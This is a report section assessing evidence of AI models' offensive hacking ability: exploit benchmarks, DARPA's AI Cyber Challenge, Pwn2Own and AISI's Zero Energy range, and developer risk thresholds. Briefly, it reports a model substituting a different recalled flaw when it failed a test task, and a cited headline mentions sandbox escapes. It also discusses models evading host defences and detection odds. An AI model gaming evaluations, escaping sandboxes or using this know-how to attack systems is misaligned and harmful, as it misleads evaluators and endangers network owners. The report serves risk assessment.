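OpenAI doubts the figure it reported. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Mythos Preview had produced its unusually reliable exploit on the same task. The fixes for all 41 flaws are public, as are exploits for some of them, so a newer model may have seen more of the answers during training.

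To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit the step limit. Memory may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100%, because the new test also requires exploits to work in official releases of Chrome, and some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable. The new score is still better evidence of Astra's ability than the earlier 100%. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

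| ExploitGym, September 2026 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May gave it a success rate of 17%. The later scores aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and ran its own models without a time limit. OpenAI also doesn't give a separate figure for runs with the defences on, which would be more informative about hardened targets. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Opus 5 on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the Firefox test. It released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes further progress in finding flaws.

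In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public less than four months later. However, OpenAI measured these scores without the safeguards that make the public version refuse to build exploits.

It is less clear how well this carries over to the hardest real targets. OpenAI's experts report that Astra built working exploits against a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular, a security lab that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, some of them with zero-days in browsers and phones, but none of the seven in the hardest category. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI doesn't explain what Irregular counts as fully hardened, so it is hard to tell whether the two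 findings conflict.

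## What do hacking competitions show?

In a competition, unlike in a developer's own tests, outsiders set the task and judge the entries, and failures are usually public. But a result may be weak evidence that AI can break into hardened targets if the task was easier than a break-in. The largest AI hacking contest so far was mainly about defence.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. The most detailed account comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records. (Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.)

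The final ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams couldn't touch their systems. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organisers sent out 53 tasks based on real software, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox, and scored 48 of them. In 16 of the scored tasks, the system had to search a whole program for flaws. In the other 32, it received a change to the code and had to look for flaws in or near that change.

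The organisers planted 63 flaws in the scored tasks. They wrote most of these by hand, based on old flaws, so that the AI couldn't recall the answers from its training data. They also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed inputs into one part of the software so that a fuzzer can test it. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one.

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Points |
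|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's bug report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A correct link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three types of submission were worth full points if they arrived immediately and half at the deadline. Wrong answers reduced a system's score for the whole task, by 6% if half its submissions were correct and by 13% if 40% were. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because DARPA wanted tools that would help the people who maintain software.

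### How the finalists searched

All seven systems ran fuzzers on many processors at once. Most also had language models read the code, pick out suspicious places and try to write an input that would trigger a fault there.

The two methods complemented each other. If a fuzzer can't get past a check that accepts only properly compressed data, a language model can read the check and write a short script that produces such data, and the fuzzer can then try millions of variations. Even a failed attempt by the model may give the fuzzer a starting point close to the flaw. The fuzzer's output can also show the model which parts of the program the fuzzer hasn't reached.

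Teams relied on the models to very different degrees. The team 42-b3yond-6ug mostly used ordinary fuzzing and program analysis, and used models for supporting tasks such as writing the first inputs. Theori, a security company, used models for most of the process, from choosing suspicious code to writing the patch. The team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain did very little to improve its fuzzers and instead wrote 23 separate model-driven strategies.

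### The August 2025 results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the main results. Andrew Carney, the programme manager, gave the semifinal counts in his slides for the award ceremony.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
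| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Some reports of the final give a success rate of 77% instead of 86% for the same 54 discoveries. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, divided the 54 by 70 planted flaws, but the competition's administrator later determined that there had been only 63. The correction also raised the share patched from 61% to 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's text describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

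The jump from the semifinal partly reflects different conditions. In the semifinal, the systems ran inside a tightly restricted environment, and a team couldn't submit a patch unless its own system had first found the flaw. The final dropped both restrictions.

The systems analysed 54 million lines of code, at a cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define a task as any one successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, so this is not the cost per flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would pay for about 2,400 successes. DARPA counted only 72 different flaws, planted and real, so the successes probably include repeated proofs of the same flaw. One team, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before its system crashed. Dividing the total spending by 72 gives a cost of about $5,000 per flaw. A single system might spend less per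 flaw, since seven teams were paying to search the same code.

DARPA counted 18 real flaws when it announced the results, 12 in Java programs and six in C, including one that the software's maintainers had found at around the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. Every finalist found at least one. Nobody had planted these flaws, so finding them is better evidence that the systems would work outside the contest than finding planted ones.

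### What drove the scores

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the security company Trail of Bits, which had 219.4. Theori came third with 210.7.

Much of Atlanta's lead came from keeping its system running. Zhang and colleagues found that the Trail of Bits and Theori systems were competitive early on but showed no activity after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of accuracy. Theori led it by about seven points before penalties but lost 16 points because fewer than half of its submissions were correct.

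The final ranking doesn't reliably show which team was best at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, but a bug in its patch submission system left it in sixth place overall. Its proof score also shows how far a team could get with mostly traditional fuzzing.

To find out how much the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws. They ran it three times, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 in total. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching. The fuzzer's task was easier than the finalists', though, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw.

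The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Some could be triggered only with a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, and others were behind a text pattern or a mathematical condition that random changes would almost never satisfy. Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to the language models. All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain is good evidence for this, because it found several flaws that the fuzzer couldn't, using only models and basic fuzzing. Theori, whose system relied heavily on models, had the best proof score in Java. Nearly all the Java tasks came early, while most of the systems were still working, so those scores reflect skill better than the overall ranking does.

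In 15 of these 22 cases, however, the system was examining a code change, which showed roughly where to look. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while Wireshark alone has 4.9 million.

The systems also failed in ways that had little to do with finding flaws. Wireshark's many large harnesses filled disks or used up memory. One flaw appeared only when the program processed the same input twice, so systems that checked each proof only once rejected valid ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard methods would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

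### Eighty-three flaws after the contest

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, with up to $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000.

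This is stronger evidence than the final, because the flaws were real and some of the software was already heavily tested. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers disable devices common in critical infrastructure. But people chose the projects, and the teams had to rework their systems after the contest, which had supplied neatly packaged tasks. Like Anthropic's counts, the total leaves out failed searches.

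Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, wasn't surprised when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following month. He called it "very cool" but said this had been the reality in his field for a while. His account fits Epoch AI's suspicion that cheaper tools could already find many of the same flaws.

### What the challenge says about attack

Much of this skill carries over to attacks, because attackers also need to find flaws and work out which inputs trigger them. The systems did this in real software without human help, using models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well over a year old. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in the whole final (87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits), roughly a tenth of a criminal syndicate's budget for one operation on RAND's scale. The finalists' systems are also open source, so attackers can run them and swap in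 better models.

Even the tasks with code changes test a skill that attackers could use. Anyone can watch the changes to an open-source project, so an attacker whose system checks each one might find a new flaw before the maintainers do.

On the other hand, a proof only had to trigger a fault, not take control of a computer. The organisers also compiled the programs with sanitizers, tools that stop a program as soon as it makes certain mistakes, including some that would do no visible harm in normal use. Some planted flaws only made a program hang or run out of memory, and a few were artificial backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag". As the ExploitBench results suggest, a system with many proofs may have few usable exploits.

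The finalists also had the source code, as Mythos Preview did. Medical device software typically comes as machine code, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse these devices. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI still has difficulty with machine code.

No one was defending the programs, either. The AI systems could crash a program thousands of times without an administrator noticing, and they didn't have to break into a network or stay hidden there. The challenge is therefore good evidence that AI could automate much of the search for flaws by mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about the later stages of an intrusion.

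### Contests with opponents

DARPA's earlier contest, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, involved attacks, unlike the 2025 final. Seven automated systems competed against each other for more than eight hours. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies and exploit the same flaws in its opponents' copies. However, the programs were custom-made and ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest, whereas the 2025 finalists worked on real software.

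The winner, Mayhem, then played against people in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In such contests, players earn points by breaking into deliberately flawed programs and retrieving a secret text, the "flag". The programme's manager, Mike Walker, said that any result other than last place would be "shocking" (DARPA, 2016), and Mayhem did finish last.

AI has done much better since. In a 2025 capture-the-flag contest that the research group Palisade organised with the training company Hack The Box, the best AI teams placed in the top 5%. But players in these contests know that every puzzle has a solution, and the designers usually build each one around a known technique. Someone attacking a hardened target may spend months on a program that has no usable flaw. A good capture-the-flag result shows that an AI can use and combine common techniques. That is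 a useful early signal, but only weak evidence that the AI could carry out state-grade operations.

Bug-bounty programs have more realistic targets, because companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their live products. The platforms that run these programs rank people by their valid reports. In mid-2025 XBOW, an automated system from a startup of the same name, reached the top of the US ranking at HackerOne, one of the largest platforms. The companies judged whether its reports were valid, after XBOW's staff had reviewed them.

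Leaderboards reward volume, so an AI system that finds many moderate flaws in ordinary websites can outrank a specialist who spends a year on one exploit chain for a phone. The best attackers may not appear, since state agencies don't report the flaws they find to HackerOne. The individual reports would be more informative than the rank, but companies keep many of them private.

### An AI victory over databases

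The ZeroDay.Cloud contest in December 2025 came closer to testing hardened software. Contestants had to run their own code on widely used open-source products in a live demonstration. A team from Theori won with Xint Code, an AI tool that grew out of Theori's work for DARPA. The tool's exploits worked against the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB and earned the team $90,000.

Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) describes how little work this took. The team gave the tool each database's entire source code and let it run without any special harnesses. For each database, the team used the tool's top-ranked flaw on stage. According to Security Boulevard's *AI Tools Expose PostgreSQL and MariaDB Flaws Hidden for Decades* (2026), some of the flaws from this work were more than 20 years old.

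Theori says that no human took part in the analysis, but it doesn't say who wrote the exploits. If its researchers did, the AI found the flaws but people did the harder work of exploiting them. Theori also says that Xint Code beat every human team. It did win overall, but *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025), by the organiser, Wiz, lists four other successful entries against Redis and two against PostgreSQL. MariaDB was the only database that Xint Code alone exploited. The result still shows that an AI tool could find flaws in software that many companies depend on, and that these flaws were good enough to win against skilled people.

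### Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is the best-known contest for attacks on finished products. Contestants prepare exploits in advance and demonstrate them to judges. Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, requires entries to get past the target's normal defences, including randomised memory and any sandbox. At the October 2026 event in Ireland, a contestant had three attempts of ten minutes each, so an exploit that worked once in a hundred tries would almost certainly have failed. The phones ran the latest software with every available update (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026).

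By the May contest in Berlin, most teams were already using AI agents to choose where to attack, find flaws or build exploits. Trend Micro, the security company behind the contest, learned this by speaking to the teams, and found that only a few had worked entirely without AI. Contestants demonstrated 47 zero-days in targets that included Microsoft's Edge browser and VMware ESXi, software that keeps customers apart on shared computers.

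The increase in entries may be a better signal than the winners. Submissions to the Zero Day Initiative had risen 450% in a year, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), and Pwn2Own's organisers turned away people with working exploits for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative attributed the increase in contest entries directly to AI, but he said researchers had used it to write the registration documents as well as to find flaws, so some of the increase reflects easier paperwork.

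One of the rejected researchers had a full exploit chain for Firefox on Windows and reported it to Mozilla instead. Mozilla's fix then broke other contestants' Firefox entries, which suggests that several people had found the same flaw independently. If AI leads many researchers to the same flaws, stockpiled zero-days, including those held by states, may lose their value faster.

For the Ireland event, the organisers capped entries at 80 and, with up to ten exceptions, required contestants to have already earned at least $15,000 from the programme. Contestants found 98 zero-days. A team competing as Xint, the name of Theori's tool, came second after attacking a Google Pixel 10 phone remotely. In *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, Gibson (2026) calls the attack a "bug collision", the contest's term for using a flaw that someone else has already found or reported. Xint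 won $150,000, half the listed prize. This may be the closest thing to an AI victory at Pwn2Own so far, but Gibson doesn't say how much of the work the AI did.

An unaided win by an AI would be much stronger evidence than anything from DARPA's challenge, because the AI would have to find a flaw in a current product and exploit it with the defences on, in front of independent judges. The win would count as unaided only if the AI built the whole exploit chain from a general instruction such as "take over this phone".

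The audience at a ten-minute demonstration couldn't tell whether the AI built the exploit overnight or ten researchers worked on it for six months. The organisers could find out by asking the team for the complete record of its prompts, tool use and failed attempts, including those on other products.

Nobody has publicly documented such a win, but this is weak evidence that AI can't do it. An AI company whose model breaks into a browser has good reason to tell the browser's maker at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview's exploits, instead of saving the flaw for a contest. The prizes are small for such companies, and the entry rules now favour established contestants. AI may also be making some of the exploits used in contests cheap to produce. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, an automated OpenAI system produced 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of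 a Linux desktop, for about $1,279 each. Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for an exploit of this kind.

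## Can AI break into a well-defended test network?

Most of the results so far concern one program on one machine. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, so range tests can cover much more of an intrusion, from an attacker's first foothold to control of the most important servers. The main public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after release. In December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest range yet.

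### What a range tests

In a test such as ExploitBench, the model receives a flaw and knows which program to attack. On a range, it first has to work out which machines exist, which matter and in what order to attack them. It also has to record what it finds and connect it to later discoveries, because a password that is useless on the first machine may open a server the model reaches ten hours later.

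Recovering from errors matters at least as much. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one. If any failure ends the attack, the model finishes 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If the model notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, its chance of completing each step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing to 92%. Two models with the same score on single-flaw tasks could therefore perform very differently on a test network if one recovers from errors better. In practice, the odds vary from step to step, and a model can't always undo a failure that crashes a server or locks an account.

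### The Last Ones

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI deliberately left a route through the network. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

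In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Accounts of GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones differ. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes in ten attempts, and gentic.news reports two. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with such similar results. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

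The Last Ones was good evidence that a model could link dozens of steps without help, but weak evidence of how it would do against hardened targets. The defences were poor and, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, a solution was certain to exist. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that it already had access to.

### Zero Energy

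AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its design. Nobody planted a route for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether models could discover and exploit a way through such a network by themselves.

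*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a defended network with three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each part has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer, the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and protective software looks for malicious activity.

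Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove this, it had to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective, and no human helped them.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
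|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that some news coverage compared this time with the five months people spent building the range, which is a different task from breaking into it. Sol might also have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

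Even at the median cost, RAND's $1,000 upper limit for a hobbyist's operation would pay for almost six runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The run costs cover only the use of the model, though, and a real attacker may also have to pay for a way into the network.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its ranges before. This may be partly because its earlier ranges contained planted routes, so models had less need for original research. But Sol failed on the same network, which suggests that the Astra models are also better at such research.

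Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs had the same target. Irregular, the lab that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, used a wider set of attack scenarios that also require planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, succeeded in some of Irregular's scenarios, while Astra failed in others. Difficulty evidently varies a lot between networks, so a perfect score on one doesn't show that a model can reliably attack others.

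The result also reached the public late. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before the model came out, and published the result on 1 December, less than three weeks later. But GPT-6 Astra could do the same thing and had been out since September, so the lag for the capability itself was at least two months. Some delay is hard to avoid, because somebody has to build a sufficiently hard range first. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Two models now solve it every time, so the next model can improve on them only in speed and cost on this range.

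### How much the limits matter

The largest difference between Zero Energy and a hardened target is that the range had only automated protection, with no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and remove the intruder. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

Speed matters much more when a security team is watching for intruders. If the team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours would go unnoticed only about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and its fastest run about 57%. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how much noise the models make. But GPT-6.2 Astra's speed might make it much more dangerous, even though both models solved the range every time they finished.

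Real security teams miss attacks, too. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described two exercises in which its own hackers attacked organisations that run critical infrastructure and gained high-level control of both networks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. An unwatched range may therefore resemble some important networks, though it doesn't resemble a hardened target.

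The second large gap is the models' starting position. A mistake in the router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats this as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is poor evidence that the models can break into such a network from the internet, but much better evidence about what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment, which is how many real intrusions start. If the mistake also let the models skip some of the barriers between the three parts of the network, it helped them more than an ordinary foothold would.

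Experts had modelled the likely threats to this network and reviewed its design, but it still contained this mistake. Real networks contain such mistakes too, so an attacker who finds and uses one is doing what real attackers do.

The test network lacked some normal protections. Its systems had only the fixes available before September, so they were more than two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them, and a careful owner would have installed newer ones. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, protects login secrets from intruders who have taken over a machine. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move between machines, so the attack might have been slower or failed with Credential Guard on. These two limits matter less than the missing security team, but they mean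 the models didn't beat a fully updated network with all its defences running.

The effect of the network's size and makeup on the difficulty of an attack is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines. An attacker has less to explore and is less likely to get lost, but also lacks many of the easiest ways in, such as an employee who falls for a fake email or an old server that nobody has updated for years. Most organisations also rely on cloud services to manage logins, and the range doesn't test attacks on those.

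AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so members of the public couldn't simply repeat the attack with the released versions. This matters a great deal for the risk from ordinary users, but it has little bearing on what the models can do. An attacker who had stolen a model's weights wouldn't face the safeguards either.

The lack of internet access also limited the models, because they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the model could each improve them, and because it didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker.

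That is right for the network AISI tested, since more help is unlikely to make the models worse at attacking it, but it doesn't apply to hardened targets in general. The success rate could have been lower if the network had included a security team, current patches and a properly configured router, and nobody knows by how much. AISI still considered the evidence strong enough to support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the top level on the company's risk scale.

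### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its judgement of the test is less alarming than that title. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but warned against taking it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

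The NCSC does think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of two official security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework, though it says defenders could probably detect such attacks. Since the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, it can compare the models with secret state operations, so its caution about hardened organisations deserves some weight. But it helped review the range, so it isn't a wholly independent judge of how hard the test was.

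The NCSC's advice is mostly familiar. Organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, install fixes on the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and replace old systems that they can't update or monitor. The NCSC also says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date, and it expects open-weight models to reach similar capability during 2027.

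### Tests with defenders

AgentCyberRange, which researchers at Fudan University in China released in June 2026, includes some defences against the attacker. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tasks. One has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and the other has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks contain honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and software that blocks suspicious programs. The design also allows for an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

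The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the network tasks. The hints doubled its score on the web tasks, so much of the difficulty there was in finding the flaws. Even with hints, it failed more than half of the network tasks, which suggests it had trouble carrying out the attacks.

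The systems set off honeypots, left warning signs, failed partway through long attacks and gave different results when Liu and colleagues repeated a run. They also altered their attack code to get past host defences and found real flaws outside the benchmark, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program. The honeypots and warning signs fit the NCSC's view that defenders could probably detect AI attacks. But the evidence is old for this field, since GPT-5.5 came before both Astra models, which did not fail on Zero Energy, and before Sol, which did.

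Irregular tests evasion separately, as one of three kinds of short task. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. Such tasks can't replace a test against a live security team.

A defending team might use AI too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, a test network where defenders can use AI as freely as attackers would make real networks look safer than they are.

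### What a more telling range would contain

The most important addition is a security team with the tools and staffing of a well-run company. The team shouldn't know when the attack will start, because a team that expects an attack watches more closely than usual. Simulated employees should log in, move files and make mistakes, so the team has to pick out the attacker from ordinary activity. The testers could then report how long the model went unnoticed and how often it reached its goal before the team removed it.

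The systems should have every available fix installed on the day of the test and all their normal protections on. AISI plans to use two starting points in its next version, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, which will show whether a model can break in as well as move around. Testing on several networks with different designs, including some with cloud services, would show whether success on one carries over to others.

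The model's goal in the test should also be closer to what a state would want. Recovering an administrator's password proves control at one moment, but a spy may need to stay in the network for months and copy out a lot of data. A range could require the model to keep its access for several weeks, through restarts and password changes, and to move a large file out through a limited and monitored connection.

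Finally, professional human attackers should try the same network from the same starting point. AISI says it can't precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and a human team's time and success rate would give readers a measure of difficulty. If experienced attackers failed against the security team and a model succeeded repeatedly, that would be much stronger evidence of state-grade skill than Zero Energy provides.

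## Which danger thresholds have AI developers set and crossed?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. A company gives such a rating by comparing a model with a definition of dangerous capability that it wrote in advance, and it can use private test results to do so. A rating can therefore provide information that no public benchmark does, though how much depends on what the definition requires and how strictly the company applies it.

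### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful in real attacks. The main worry at this level is that attackers could do what they already do much more often.

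A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first starts by requiring that the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits". Exploits for known flaws (n-days) and mere crashes don't count, so even a perfect score on ExploitBench, which supplies known flaws, can't show that a model meets this condition. The exploits must also be "of all severity levels". A model that can build the most damaging exploits can presumably build milder ones, so this mostly means that the model must be able to build the worst kind, such as exploits that take over a whole computer.

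The model must also succeed "in many hardened real-world critical systems", so breaking into one browser or a simulated network isn't enough. OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened", and "critical" could mean the controls of a power station or any program that millions of people depend on. The model must also do this "without human intervention", which rules out the usual kind of AI-assisted research, in which a person suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends.

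To meet the second condition, a model that receives only "a high level desired goal" must plan a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" and carry it out "end-to-end", from the first step to the last. The condition doesn't mention zero-days, so a model could meet it by using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, as long as its plan was new.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. The company committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

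The gap between the levels may be smaller than this suggests. In a later post, OpenAI described High models as able to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. The first ability is close to Critical, except that it doesn't require many systems or full autonomy. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, only seven months before Astra.

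### Thresholds based on help to attackers

Google DeepMind has defined its threshold by "uplift", the difference a model makes to what its users can do. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the threshold if it helped with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm. Earlier versions also had an autonomy threshold, much lower than OpenAI's, which a model reached if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security.

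The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but they listed automating sophisticated attacks, including discovering zero-day exploit chains, as an ability the company should investigate. These versions of both companies' policies predate Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted that model because of its hacking ability, so a company can act on a danger without a formal threshold for it.

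OpenAI also uses the idea of uplift in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts hacking ability into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 resembles High but refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

A model can provide a lot of uplift with little autonomy, or the reverse. It might help an amateur enormously by explaining known techniques, without ever finding a zero-day. Another model might find zero-days by itself but add little to a top state agency that already has plenty. Uplift is the better measure of how many people could do serious damage. But this report is more concerned with how close AI has come to the agencies' own software skills, which autonomy measures better, so OpenAI's Critical level is the most relevant of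 these thresholds.

The lack of a Critical rating for a Claude or Gemini model is not evidence that the model is weaker. Test scores are a better basis for comparison. On ExploitGym, for example, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. In August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. Its evidence included Astra's ExploitBench scores.

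Two tests by OpenAI's own experts are more informative, because the definition requires zero-days in real products. The targets were a browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened and widely used. According to OpenAI, Astra started with a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research.

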